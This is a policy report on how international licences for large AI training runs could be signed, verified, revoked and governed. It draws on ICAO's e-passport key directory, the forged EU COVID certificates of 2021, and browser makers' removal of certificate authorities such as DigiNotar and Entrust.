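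Fine-tuning, which adapts a model after its main training run, used to take a small share of training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning stage of Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much compute as the main run. For DeepSeek-R1, a later model trained to reason, they estimate that all training after the main run took roughly 20% of the total. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* likewise describes a shift from the time when the main run took 90–99% of training compute. A licence that didn't cover later training could now miss a large part of what makes a model capable.

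A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), limits training to 10^24 FLOP and further training of models that existed before the agreement to 10^23 FLOP. A licence could also have a separate cap for fine-tuning. At the same ratio, the example licence would allow another 2×10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning.

The licence would also need to state when the run ends. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's life. This prevents a developer from restarting the compute count by renaming a half-trained model, but a life defined this way has no clear end, and Erben and colleagues warn that continuous training makes it harder to identify a separate "training run". A licence could define the run as all training that starts from one named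 set of parameters, between two dates. Any later licence for the same model would then state the compute already used. If a developer merged two models, the new total would include the compute used for both, as under the Commission's rules, so the developer could not use two licences for 2×10^26 FLOP to produce one model trained with 4×10^26 FLOP unnoticed.

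## How e-passport checks share signing keys between countries

An operator checking a foreign licence needs the issuing regulator's public key and good reason to believe the key is real. Border officers have the same problem with foreign passports. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, says more than a billion e-passports are in circulation. Each contains a chip with data that the issuing country has signed. An officer in Kenya can check a Norwegian signature without contacting Norway, but only if Kenya already has the right Norwegian keys. ICAO has run a directory for sharing these keys since 2007.

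### One check at the border

When a Norwegian traveller puts a passport on the reader, a full check by Kenya's border system has six steps:

1. Read the chip. It holds the details printed in the passport, the holder's photograph and a signed list of hashes called the Document Security Object. Hash the details and the photograph, and compare the results with the list. If someone has swapped the photograph, its hash won't match.
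2. Check the signature on the list of hashes, using the key in a document signer certificate. This certificate belongs to the office that produces Norway's passports.
3. Check the signature on the document signer certificate, using the key in Norway's national root certificate.
4. Find the national root certificate on Kenya's trust list. The chain ends here.
5. Make sure that neither certificate is on Norway's revocation list, which names any that Norway has cancelled, for instance because someone stole the key.
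6. Compare the traveller's face with the photograph on the chip.

Small RSA keys like those used earlier can show how the two signatures fit together. Suppose Norway's root key has the public numbers 33 and 3 and the secret number 7. The passport office's key has the public numbers 55 and 3 and the secret number 27. To certify the office's key, the root authority applies the crude hash from the licence example to the key's public digits (5, 5 and 3), which gives 5×1 + 5×2 + 3×3 = 24. It raises 24 to the power of 7 and divides by 33. The remainder, 18, is the signature on the document signer certificate. The office then signs a passport whose hash is 8 by raising 8 to the power of 27 and dividing by 55. The remainder, 2, is the signature on the passport.

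At the border, the system cubes 2 and gets 8, which matches the passport. It cubes 18 to get 5,832, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 24, which matches the certificate. A forger could generate a new key and sign a false passport that passes the first check, but it would fail the second because only the root authority can sign a certificate for the new key.

The two levels of keys limit the damage if one is stolen, as they do for website certificate authorities. Countries generally use a root key for three to five years, and commonly replace a document signer key after three months or 100,000 passports, whichever comes first. A country that issues a million passports a year so needs at least ten signer keys a year, but it rarely has to use the root key. If the country revokes a stolen signer key, up to 100,000 genuine passports will fail the check along with any forgeries.

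A licensing regulator would face much less disruption, since it could sign a dozen licences again the same day.

### How ICAO collects and publishes the keys

If 160 countries exchanged keys in pairs, they would need 12,720 arrangements, and each country would have to contact the other 159 whenever it changed its root. With the directory, each country can upload its keys once. Participants upload document signer certificates and revocation lists, and ICAO checks these against the participant's national root before publishing them. In 2020 ICAO's governing council required participants to upload the keys needed to authenticate all their e-passports, with the national root as the minimum (ICAO, 2025).

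ICAO takes more care over the root certificate, since everything else depends on it. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an official can deliver the certificate in person, or a government can send it by diplomatic pouch or email. If the government uses email, the recipient must confirm the certificate through a separate channel, for example by comparing its hash with a printed copy sent by diplomatic mail. An attacker who replaced the key in the email would then also have to replace the printed hash. The government then deposits the root in a formal "key import ceremony". Participants completed 24 of these ceremonies in 2025, 13 with a representative present in Montreal, according to ICAO's *PKD Board Annual Report 2025* (2026).

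ICAO publishes the root certificates together in its Master List, which anyone can download. The first edition, in March 2020, had 251 certificates, according to Biometric Update's *ICAO publishes Master List of digital certificates for biometric passport authentication*. The edition of 15 July 2026 has 579, according to ICAO. The list has several certificates per issuer because many passports last ten years, so border systems still need roots that a country stopped using years ago.

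ICAO signs the list with a key certified under the UN's root certificate, which is itself on the list. A forger could produce a false list containing a false UN root, so users need to confirm the UN certificate some other way. ICAO supplies it to states on request. It also advises border authorities to collect each country's root from several sources, such as direct exchanges and the master lists that other countries publish, because a root is safer to trust when more copies of it agree.

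A place on the Master List means only that ICAO received the key through diplomatic channels. Each user has to set its own policy on which certificates to trust, and ICAO warns that some may not meet the technical standard. It keeps faulty certificates available because valid passports depend on them. Until 2021 it put them in a separate part of the directory, but it stopped because the directory has no regulatory role.

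The directory contains no traveller data because the check doesn't need any. A border system can download the keys in advance and check signatures on its own computers, so ICAO's *ePassport Validation* can state that no personal data is exchanged. Neither ICAO nor Norway has to know that the traveller is in Kenya. An operator could check a licence's signature in the same way, without telling a foreign government that a developer was about to start a large training run.

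On 27 March 2026 ICAO launched a new version of the directory. ICAO announced that it covers more kinds of document, including digital visas and new electronic identity cards, and has live dashboards on which participants can monitor their data. It also has easier interfaces for non-specialist staff, and services for companies. According to ICAO (2025), the new system can also technically share keys for digital personnel licences and "other trust credentials". Similar software could presumably distribute AI regulators' keys, although AI licensing is far outside ICAO's remit.

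### How many countries join, and how many check

ICAO (2026) counted 110 participants in the directory in June 2026. At least six of them are not ICAO member states: the UN, the European Union, the Southern African Development Community, Hong Kong, Macao and Bermuda. More than 160 of ICAO's 193 member states issue e-passports, but at most 104 states, or about 65% of the issuers, had joined the directory 19 years after it opened.

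Some participants have joined without supplying their keys. At the end of 2025 there were 107 participants, but the Master List had certificates from only 95 issuers. New participants have 15 months to become active, and nine had joined within the previous 15 months, which may explain much of the difference.

There seems to be no public count of how many countries check the signatures at their borders. The number of participants is a poor guide, because a country can join to make its own passports easier to check abroad without ever checking anyone else's, and a country can download the keys without joining.

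Indirect evidence suggests that many border posts still skip the check. In late 2025 ICAO's assembly called on states to use the directory's data in border control. ICAO's *TAG/TRIP/5 Report* (2025), from a meeting of its technical advisers that November, endorsed work on "increasing" the checking of chips at borders. De Jonge (2025), who chaired the directory's board, listed proper use by all participants among its goals. These would be odd priorities if nearly every border post already did the full check. ICAO points out that an e-passport has little advantage over a paper one without it.

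In July 2024, ICAO wrote to the member states that issued e-passports but were not participants to ask why they hadn't joined. Only seven of the dozens of states replied, so the evidence is thin. Their reasons included lack of knowledge, unfinished discussions about which authority should be responsible, and cost. The cost probably includes more than the fee, which is $18,421.85 for 2026, since equipping border posts and training staff must cost most countries far more.

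Countries that join still face practical problems. Newer participants tend to have little experience of issuing or checking electronic documents, according to ICAO (2026), and its coaching programme can't provide all the training they need. A border system may also lack the issuing country's root certificate, because many countries have not joined and exchanging certificates directly takes time.

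Checks can also fail because a passport is faulty. Many chips have their own secret key, which lets a reader detect a copied chip, but some countries have left out data that the reader needs for this test. A failed reading may also mean that the passport has no chip, since some countries have both electronic and older passports in circulation and the printed page doesn't show which kind a traveller has. ICAO's *ePassport Validation Roadmap Tool* suggests that border systems display a message such as "Authentication Failed – Check if ePassport" in these cases. An officer who sees many harmless failures may well start to ignore them.

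### Letting companies use the keys

Data-centre companies, rather than border officers, would check training licences. Anyone can download ICAO's data, but its standard terms allow only non-commercial use (ICAO, 2026). In 2021 ICAO began a pilot that relaxes this rule for companies that sign an agreement. The pilot had 28 companies by June 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Airport digital ID pilot projects draw vendor, national players*, and now has 50.

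Companies may use the keys only to check travel documents and health certificates as part of travel-related processes, and their agreements restrict what they can offer to governments. A permanent, paid programme is due to replace the pilot. In March 2026 ICAO expected to launch it that September, but ICAO's *Private sector pilot* now gives a launch date of 2027. New companies had until 16 August 2026 to join the pilot.

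The pilot shows that governments will let companies use official keys without also giving those companies access to government databases or any power to sign. But its terms would suit AI licensing badly. The companies in ICAO's pilot choose to check documents because it helps their business. An operator would have a legal duty to check, so it shouldn't have to wait for a contract or risk losing access when a pilot ends. Letting every operator use the keys free of charge would be simpler. ICAO already offers the keys that verify health certificates free to everyone, following a 2022 decision by its board.

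### What carries over to training licences

The two-level hierarchy, the separate confirmation of each root and the published list would work for training licences with little change. They might work better than they do for passports, because there would be far fewer issuers and documents. If 20 regulators took part, an operator could confirm all 20 root keys by hand.

A licensing scheme should update its list more often than ICAO, which normally publishes its Master List every three months. If a regulator changed its root key just after an update, an operator relying on a list updated on that schedule could reject genuine licences for almost three months, far longer than the example run could be delayed. Regulators could avoid this by announcing new keys well before using them and sending operators each change immediately.

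Regulators could also replace weak keys faster than passport offices can. ICAO's advisers warn that an attacker with a quantum computer could work out a country's secret signing key from its public certificate and issue false passports. They want all countries to issue passports with quantum-safe signatures by 2035. Passports issued just before the change could remain in use for another decade. Training licences last for months, so a regulator could replace every old signature within a year.

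The Master List would help less in deciding whose licences to accept. Every country may issue passports to its own citizens, so once Kenya knows that a key is Norway's, it has little reason to question Norway's authority to issue the passport. With training licences, participating countries would first have to agree which authorities may license which runs, and when to expel an authority.

The list would also need to state what each key is for. Mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao issue separate passports, but their certificates have the same country code, so a border system also has to read the organisation's name to tell them apart. If a country had separate regulators for civilian and military AI, for example, and the list identified keys only by country, an operator's software could confuse one regulator's key with the other's.

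The e-passport system's approach to revocation would only partly work for training licences. A passport revocation list cancels signing certificates, not individual passports. If a traveller reports a passport stolen, its signature remains valid, and border officers need a separate Interpol database to find out about the theft. A cancelled training licence would also keep its valid signature, so operators would need a separate record of cancellations. ICAO's 90-day limit between revocation lists would also be much too long for training. Countries can publish a new list sooner, but an operator that checked for one only every 90 days could let the example developer use 78% of its compute cap after a cancellation.

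Passports also have an advantage in identifying the holder, because the signature protects the photograph and a traveller can't give their face to someone else. The closest equivalent for an organisation is a secret key like the one inside the passport chip, which works like the holder's key in the example licence. But a company could share its key with another firm or have it stolen.

A border officer also makes one decision in a few seconds, and the directory does not need to record how often anyone has used a passport. A training run lasts for months, so operators would need to get a record of its compute use from somewhere else.

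The most worrying part of the precedent is that many countries with signed chips and access to the keys still may not check the signatures. A licensing law could require operators to check every licence and keep a record, and regulators could occasionally send them a test licence with a bad signature to see whether they refuse it. The law would also need to specify what happens after a failed check. Border officers can examine the booklet instead, but an operator would have only a file, so it should hold the booking until the regulator supplies a copy that passes.

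## The EU COVID certificate and the forged certificates of 2021

The EU's digital COVID certificate used two levels of keys, as e-passports do, but far more people checked it. By the autumn of 2021, private businesses such as restaurants were using it to verify documents from foreign governments, much as operators would have to with AI training licences. That October, official apps accepted forged certificates in the names of Adolf Hitler and Mickey Mouse, and the EU had no shared list for revoking individual certificates.

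### How the certificate worked

The certificate was a QR code, on paper or on a phone, that recorded a vaccination, a negative test or a recovery from COVID-19. Georgoulias, Pedersen and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 vaccination certificates in the Darkweb*, describe how a country issued one after a vaccination and how others checked it:

1. A health worker typed the person's details into a web application, which hashed them and sent the hash to a national server.
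2. The server, which held the signing keys of all the country's issuing bodies, signed the hash and sent back the signature.
3. The application packed the details and the signature into a QR code.
4. The country sent its public keys to a European gateway, from which every other country downloaded them.
5. Verification apps fetched the latest keys from their own national server every 24 hours and stored them, so they could check a signature offline.

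Health workers could get a signature on whatever they typed without ever handling a signing key. On 1 July 2021, the day the gateway opened, Deuse (2021), in *Flaws found in EU digital vaccine pass*, reported a warning from the German security firm GData that anyone who stole a pharmacy's log-in could create certificates at will, and that nobody could revoke them. A month earlier, testers had reported a similar weakness in Switzerland's system, which joined the EU's that July. According to NCSC's *SwissCovid Public Security Test Current Findings* (2022), a leftover test function would sign any input it received.

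The European Commission was more confident. In August, Reynders (2021), the EU's justice commissioner, wrote in *Answer to question on attempts to forge the Digital Green Pass* that the certificate was secure and cited its chain of keys. The chain was probably sound, but it did not protect against someone who could log in and ask for a signature. By 18 October, countries had generated more than 591 million certificates, according to the European Commission's *The EU Digital COVID Certificate* (2021).

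### The last week of October 2021

The trouble began when a seller on a hacker forum advertised working certificates in any name for €300 each. When the Dutch broadcaster RTL contacted him, he produced a French certificate in the name of Adolf Hitler, with a birth date of 1 January 1900, according to Republika's *Mickey Mouse and Hitler got Covid certificates following cyber attacks* (2021). He said he could make certificates only for France and Poland, but every member state accepted the others' certificates, so one from either country would have worked throughout the EU.

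According to Threatpost (2021), several people reported finding the Hitler code online on Tuesday 26 October. On Wednesday, the Italian news agency ANSA reported that several sellers were offering passes signed with a stolen key, and national health authorities agreed the same day to coordinate their response. The Dutch health ministry was by then investigating because its own app had shown green for the Hitler code (Euro Weekly News, *Adolf Hitler Covid pass investigated by Dutch police*, 2021).

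On Thursday, the Italian and German apps still accepted the Hitler certificate, but the one for SpongeBob SquarePants, which the Italian app had accepted in an earlier test, now failed. The Dutch had updated their scanner app to block the Hitler code, according to The Brussels Times' *Dutch authorities investigate QR-code for 'Adolf Hitler'*. Countries were evidently responding in different ways and at different speeds. Some withdrew a key, a change that might not reach other countries' apps for a day, while the Dutch blocked one code in one app. Threatpost mentioned reports that somebody had revoked the key behind the Hitler certificate on Wednesday. If so, the change had not reached the Italian and German apps by Thursday morning.

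News reports also differed on which countries' keys had signed the certificates. BleepingComputer listed France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, North Macedonia and Poland. The security blog that Educated Guesswork's *The EU vaccine passport compromise and how to (maybe) fix it* relied on counted only three, mostly North Macedonia but also France and Poland. It noted that many certificates named a different country from the one whose key had signed them, so the longer list may include countries that were only named in the certificates.

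The apps should have caught this mismatch. *EU Digital COVID Certificate Reference Implementations* (Hummel and Bointon, 2022), an audit of the EU's model software for the Commission, found that the Android verification app still did not compare the country that signed a certificate with the country named in it. A certificate signed in North Macedonia could appear on screen as German. Countries adapted this software for their national apps, and some may have added the check.

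### The Commission's explanation and its gaps

The Commission told Threatpost in a statement on 28 October that, on the information available, "the cryptographic keys used to sign certificates have not been compromised". The forged certificates had apparently come from people "with valid credentials to access the national IT systems", or from someone misusing such credentials. French and Polish authorities were still investigating and were considering forged documents and identity theft as possible causes.

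Some evidence supports this account. Each country kept its own keys, so a key leak would have required separate thefts in at least three countries, as *EU Green Passport System Breach* also argued at the time. The birth date on the Hitler certificate also supports it, though weakly. Hitler was born in 1889, but the seller used 1 January 1900, the earliest birth date allowed by the technical rules, at least in their March 2022 version. He may have been filling in an official form that rejected anything earlier, but a thief with the key might also have stayed within the rules so that apps could read the certificate.

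The statement fits North Macedonia less well. The Connexion's *France and Poland open probe into Hitler and Spongebob health passes* reported that experts suspected web portals there were unprotected, which would have let people create certificates without credentials. The authorities switched the portal off. It remains unclear whether the French and Polish certificates came from a corrupt health worker, a stolen password or false paperwork.

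Georgoulias and colleagues, writing a month later, still thought a key might have leaked. They looked at 27 dark-web marketplaces and shops. Most sellers claimed to have access to an issuing system, either through a healthcare worker or by hacking. One shop displayed certificates that were issued to invented people and apparently registered in Italy. Those that the researchers could scan passed in the French and Danish apps. A video from the same shop showed over 1,700 sales worth more than $450,000, though these are the seller's own figures. The researchers traced one working sample to a real person who had posted the certificate publicly, so a working sample doesn't always mean that a seller can make more.

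### Cancelling a key or cancelling a certificate

The cause mattered because it determined which remedy would work.

| | Cancel the signing key | Cancel single certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on honest holders | Everyone whose certificate it signed needs a new one | None |
| If someone has stolen the key | Stops all the forgeries | Stops only those that investigators have found |
| If someone has misused the issuing system | Stops existing forgeries, but the intruder can get new ones signed with the next key | Stops known forgeries, but somebody still has to shut the intruder out |
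| What it needed in October 2021 | An update to the key list, which already existed | A shared list, which did not exist |

North Macedonia seems to have cancelled its key. Its health ministry said that attackers had generated four false certificates, and told everyone with an EU certificate from the national portal to generate a new one. The United Nations' *COVID-19 Response and Recovery Fund Global Annual Report 2021* (2022) records 179,898 downloads of EU certificates from the country's website. Some of those must have come after the attack, and some people probably downloaded more than one, but cancelling the key may well have invalidated tens of thousands of genuine certificates.

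The ministry said replacing a certificate took less than a minute. That was true for people who heard the announcement and had internet access. Someone carrying a printed code might have learned of the problem only when a border officer or a waiter rejected it.

Revoking a signing key in France or Poland would have affected far more people. A security executive told Threatpost that revocation could affect 278 million EU citizens, but that figure is much too high for any one key, since a country's key signs only that country's certificates. The member states instead agreed to block two individual certificates. They had no shared list, so each country had to add the block to its own app.

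If someone had stolen a key, blocking individual certificates would have been useless, because the thief could have kept making new ones with any name and date. Educated Guesswork considered the alternative of publishing a list of all the genuine certificates, so that apps could reject everything else. For Poland, with nearly 40 million people and a 16-byte hash for each certificate, the list would have been about 640 megabytes, too large to send to every phone. A similar list for 20 training licences would take 320 bytes.

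### The revocation exchange of 2022

From the start, EU law had allowed countries to exchange lists of cancelled certificates directly. On 21 March 2022 the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/483* (2022), which set rules for sending the lists through the gateway instead. The decision explains that this was needed because apps could spot a forged signature at once, but couldn't detect a properly signed certificate obtained by fraud unless the issuing country told the others.

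To cancel a certificate, the issuing country hashes its signature with SHA-256 and keeps the first 128 bits. It puts the result in a batch of up to 1,000, all made with the same signing key and with the same expiry date, then signs the batch and uploads it to the gateway. The gateway passes the batch on unchanged to the other countries, whose apps can compare it with the codes they scan. The batch contains no names or reasons for cancellation. The gateway deletes it once it expires. Countries outside the EU whose certificates the Commission recognised could upload lists too.

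Participation was optional, as the rules said only that a country that revoked certificates "may" submit them. The rules also stated that no country should be able to revoke another's certificates, but Hummel and Bointon found that neither the gateway nor the model Android app enforced this. One country could have cancelled another's certificates, at least wherever national software had not added a check. The risk to travellers was remote, but the same gap would be more serious in AI licensing because a government could use it to halt a rival country's training run.

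The new rules applied from 25 April 2022, almost ten months after the gateway opened and six months after the Hitler certificate. By then countries had issued more than 1.7 billion certificates. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)753* (2022), 17 member states required the certificate for travel within the EU in March 2022, seven in May and none by August. The exchange was therefore available for only about the last three months in which any member state required the certificate for such travel.

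In an announcement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU Digital COVID Certificate*, the Commission described the number of fraudulent or mistaken certificates as very low. But the October forgeries attracted attention because the names on them were absurd, and a false certificate in an ordinary buyer's name would have looked like any other certificate.

### Lessons for training licences

A licensing regulator should protect access to its issuing system as carefully as its signing key. Health services had to let thousands of people request signatures quickly, but a regulator that issues a dozen licences a year doesn't, so it could do without a web portal. It could also check every week that the signatures its system has produced match its own decisions, or let outsiders check this through a public log.

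Test documents need to be signed with a separate key that no operator accepts. The Swiss test function shows how easily a developer's shortcut can end up in a working system, and *EU Green Passport System Breach* suggested that some of the certificates in cartoon characters' names might have begun as tests by IT staff.

Using a different key for each small batch would limit the damage from cancelling one. *A Privacy-Preserving Platform for Recording COVID-19 Vaccine Passports* (2021) proposes a key pair for every trusted health professional, so that revoking one would affect few people. A licensing regulator could use a new key for each licence, so that cancelling a key would cancel only one licence and eleven other developers could carry on training. But this would help little against theft if the regulator kept all the keys on one server, as the EU's national systems did. It would be safer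 to erase the secret half of each key as soon as it had signed its licence, though the regulator would still have to guard the higher-level key that certifies each new key.

Finally, regulators should have a working way to revoke licences, and test it with operators, before they issue the first one. The EU added revocation later, and doing so took longer than the 120 days of the example run. If operators had been able to fetch a list of cancelled licences every 24 hours, as COVID apps already did with keys, the developer could have used less than 1% of its compute cap between a cancellation and the next update. All operators would need to apply the list on the same schedule, because a developer rejected by one could otherwise try another with older data.

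## Deciding which authorities may issue licences and removing those that break the rules

Apps that checked EU COVID certificates could accept any key from the shared gateway because the member states had already agreed whose certificates to accept. For training licences, governments would still have to decide which authorities belong on the trust list and who can remove an authority that signs licences it should have refused.

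### Three ways to organise the issuing authorities

The simplest trust list has one entry, a single international body that would review every application and sign every licence. Only that body could wrongly grant a licence, but operators everywhere would accept any licence it granted by mistake. It could also wrongly refuse one, perhaps under pressure from a powerful member, and the developer would have nowhere else to apply.

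Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) argue in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that central control also risks exposing technical secrets. Officials learn these secrets when they examine the most advanced projects, and some governments might join the body to obtain them. The permanent members of the UN Security Council broadly agree on what they want from aviation rules and nuclear inspections, but their interests in AI diverge.

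Trager and colleagues would leave licensing to national regulators. Their proposed International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, checking that each had adopted common standards and could enforce them. Those standards could require national licences for models trained with more than, for example, 10^24 FLOP, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed firms and projects. The agency in Belfield's plan would also monitor companies and computing clusters itself.

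Under either plan, any recognised regulator could wrongly grant a licence that operators in every other country would accept. If 20 regulators each had the 2% yearly chance of failure assumed earlier, the chance that at least one failed in a given year would be 33%. Governments could limit the damage by recognising each regulator only for developers based in its own country. Developers might then move to the country with the laxest regulator, much as shipowners register ships in countries with lenient rules, so minimum standards would still matter.

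The main drawback of joint signatures is that each additional signer gains a veto. Requiring signatures from the developer's regulator and the regulator of the country where the chips are would avoid most of this problem. That country's government can already order its data centres to refuse a customer, so it would gain almost no new power to block a training run.

| Structure | Who can wrongly grant | Who can wrongly refuse |
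|---|---|---|
| One international issuer | That issuer | That issuer, or a state able to block its decisions |
| Recognised national issuers | Any one recognised regulator | The developer's regulator, or the international body by withdrawing recognition from the whole country |
| Joint signature | Only enough regulators acting or failing together | Any regulator whose signature the licence needs |

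### Mutual recognition in aviation

The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, already obliges countries to accept foreign regulators' certificates. *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, a South African paper for ICAO's assembly, quotes Article 33 of the treaty, which covers certificates of airworthiness and crew licences from the country where an aircraft is registered. Other countries must recognise them if the requirements behind them are "equal or above the minimum standards" under the treaty. When a Norwegian airliner lands in Kenya, the Kenyan authorities don't have to certify it again.

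A country can have good requirements but fail to enforce them, so ICAO also audits how well its members oversee safety. SGI Aviation (2011) argued that these audits could help a country decide whether to accept an aircraft's existing certification when the aircraft changes registration. An audit can also lead to help instead of exclusion. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff, and the country resolved a significant safety concern.

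Countries still judge foreign authorities and airlines for themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether foreign authorities can meet the international standards, and the EU publishes a list of airlines it bans. Trager and colleagues think leading AI states might run similar checks. But they warn that international certification could become less attractive if a leading state made foreign firms accept its monitoring.

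Every aircraft has one country of registration, which determines whose certificate counts. A training run could involve a developer in one country, a parent company in another and chips in a third. An AI agreement would need a rule assigning each run to one regulator before it could copy Article 33.

### How browser makers remove certificate issuers

Browser makers have more experience of removing issuers. Each maker chooses which certificate authorities its browser trusts, and users see a warning when a website's certificate comes from an authority that the maker has dropped.

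DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, lost its trusted status in 2011. An intruder reached its issuing servers on 1 July and created the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and thought it had contained the problem, but it had missed one for Google's websites. Attackers used that certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, almost all in Iran. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an investigation for the Dutch government, found 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. The intruder had controlled all eight issuing servers, and someone had tampered with the logs stored on them, so nobody could safely rely on any certificate from those servers.

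Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, removed DigiNotar within days of the Google certificate becoming public on 28 August. At the Dutch government's request, it exempted certificates used for public services, which the government believed were unaffected. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) announced the end of this exemption on 2 September, after a government audit reversed that assessment. Firefox could still accept DigiNotar's certificates if another trusted authority had vouched for them. Mozilla's *Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (2011) describes how Mozilla fixed this by explicitly blocking DigiNotar's keys. AI operators would need a similar block if recognised regulators could certify one another's keys.

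Symantec's removal took much longer. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Symantec had let several organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security problems there. During the investigation, Google said the number of suspect certificates had grown from an initial 127 to at least 30,000. Google first proposed refusing some of Symantec's existing certificates from August 2017, but postponed this until April 2018 after a long public debate. It started with certificates issued before June 2016, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* calls the most at risk, and refused nearly all the rest that October. Symantec sold the business to DigiCert, another certificate authority. Symantec's customers had more than a year to adapt, but they all had to replace unexpired certificates.

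Google has since adopted a gentler method, in which Chrome accepts certificates issued before a set date until they expire and refuses later ones. Chrome takes the date from a timestamp signed by a public log, so an issuer can't avoid the cut-off by backdating a certificate.

This happened to Entrust, an American company, in 2024. Dickson (2024), in *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, gave Google's reasons, which included rule violations (some wilful), late incident reports and more than six years of broken commitments. Entrust had submitted two reports on how it would improve, but neither convinced Google. Dickson said Entrust might regain trust by showing real change. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) advised Entrust's customers to move to another authority before their certificates expired.

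In 2025 Google applied the same terms to Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. The Hacker News (2025) describes Chunghwa Telecom as Taiwan's largest integrated telecoms provider and Netlock as a Hungarian digital identity company. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) again cited a pattern of compliance failures and unmet promises, and did not report a break-in at either company.

Google now also uses dated removal for routine changes. Its current policy requires certificate authorities to keep website certificates separate from other services, such as electronic signatures. Under this rule, Google scheduled the removal of three DigiCert root certificates for 1 July 2026, and DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026) told customers that older website certificates would remain trusted until they expired. Nine days later, Google notified the Spanish authority Firmaprofesional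 that it had broken the rule. The company's own incident report, *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026), says that it moved its website certificates to DigiCert's platform and did not contest the decision.

| Issuer | Removal announced | Last issue date accepted | Older certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | Late August 2011 | None | Refused at once, apart from the brief Dutch government exemption |
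| Symantec | July 2017 | 1 December 2017 | Refused in two stages, in April and October 2018 |
| Entrust | 27 June 2024 | 11 November 2024 | Accepted until expiry |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | 30 May 2025 | 31 July 2025 | Accepted until expiry |
| Firmaprofesional | 10 July 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Accepted until expiry under Google's terms, though the company planned to request full removal from 19 October |

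### Using a cut-off date for training licences

If a regulator lost its recognition through carelessness, operators could still accept licences it had issued before a cut-off date, so that developers could finish the runs it had already licensed. If those licences had the same dates as the example, the last would expire within 120 days. But if someone had stolen the regulator's key, or its officials had sold licences, operators who accepted older licences would accept false ones too. They would have to reject all of the regulator's licences, as browsers did with DigiNotar's certificates, until another authority had re-examined the genuine ones. That might take days.

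The notice period would have to be much shorter than on the web. Entrust had 137 days between the announcement and the final cut-off, long enough for a developer to obtain a licence and complete the example run. A few extra website certificates do little harm, but a regulator facing removal could approve several very large training runs on its last day. It would be safer to refuse new licences from the day of the announcement, or to accept them only with a second authority's signature. Operators would also need independent proof of the issue date, because the regulator would still have its key and could backdate licences.

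Entrust's customers could buy certificates from many other companies, but a developer whose national regulator lost recognition might have no other authority to ask for a licence. Trager and colleagues suggest that their proposed international organisation could monitor firms directly for governments that lack the staff to do so. The organisation could perhaps also review licence applications while a regulator was suspended, if the government agreed.

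### Why a state is harder to remove than a company

Google could remove Entrust without asking any government. *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) reserves such decisions to Google's "sole discretion", and Chrome updates put them into effect. Withdrawing recognition from a national AI regulator would be a diplomatic act, and if the government concerned had large data centres on its territory, it could order them to keep accepting its licences. Similarly, but on a small scale, Chrome lets a company set its own computers to trust an authority that Google has removed.

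Operators in other countries could still refuse the regulator's licences, leaving the developers it licenses with only the chips located in their own country. This would probably end frontier training in a country without large data centres, but it would make much less difference in the United States, where developers could find plenty of chips.

Belfield would rely on the chip agreement described earlier. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply of advanced chips, which are hard to stockpile because they become outdated within years or even months. Once a country complied again, the others could reassess it and resume exports. Stopping exports might work against a country that imports its chips, but slowly, because its existing data centres would keep running. It would be a weak threat against the countries that control the supply. Belfield also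 expects that an agency of US allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an agency could not threaten a Chinese regulator with removal from its list if the regulator had never been on it.

Trager and colleagues would add import bans on goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major states could start the scheme and use trade to draw in others. This dependence on large markets is a weakness, because if one important country left, others could follow or weaken their enforcement. Members would therefore hesitate to remove a major AI power. Even in the case of Symantec, which was only a company, customers got eight months longer than Google had first proposed.

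### Automatic criteria or a vote

Automatic rules can reduce this hesitation. Under Google's 2026 policy, some violations lead to a cut-off date 90 days after Google detects them. Trager and colleagues suggest a similar approach for states, making trade restrictions against uncertified countries a condition of certification. Members would then enforce the rules by default and would have to organise to avoid it. Fixed criteria also give developers some warning and make it harder to treat an ally more gently than a rival.

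A fixed rule can be harsh on a minor fault and miss a serious one. At Firmaprofesional, the rule applied to seven intermediate certificates that had never been used to issue a website certificate. Google, by contrast, removed Entrust after judging that years of separate failures formed a pattern. A government could likewise meet every formal requirement while its regulator approved whatever domestic companies wanted.

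Members voting on a removal could take such a pattern into account, and their decision might seem more legitimate than one made by officials. But they could also protect their friends. Trager and colleagues describe the referral of violations to the UN Security Council as "highly politicized" and want faster responses for AI. The United States and China could veto any Council action against their own regulators.

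Suspending regulators automatically, instead of voting to remove them, would only change which states could abuse the vote. Suppose 20 states take part and removal needs a two-thirds majority. Seven allies could then block the removal of a regulator that sold licences. If the regulator were instead suspended automatically and needed a two-thirds vote to return, seven rivals could keep it out after it had fixed the problem.

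The best arrangement is probably automatic suspension for breaches that outsiders can verify, and a vote for permanent removal. A regulator would have to stop issuing licences at once if its key were stolen, it missed an audit or it refused to admit inspectors. Auditors would end the suspension once they confirmed that the regulator had corrected the fault, so rivals could not prolong it. A coup or the abolition of the regulator should also trigger a review. Google already tells certificate authorities not to assume that trust passes to a new owner, and normally requires 30 days' notice of a sale.

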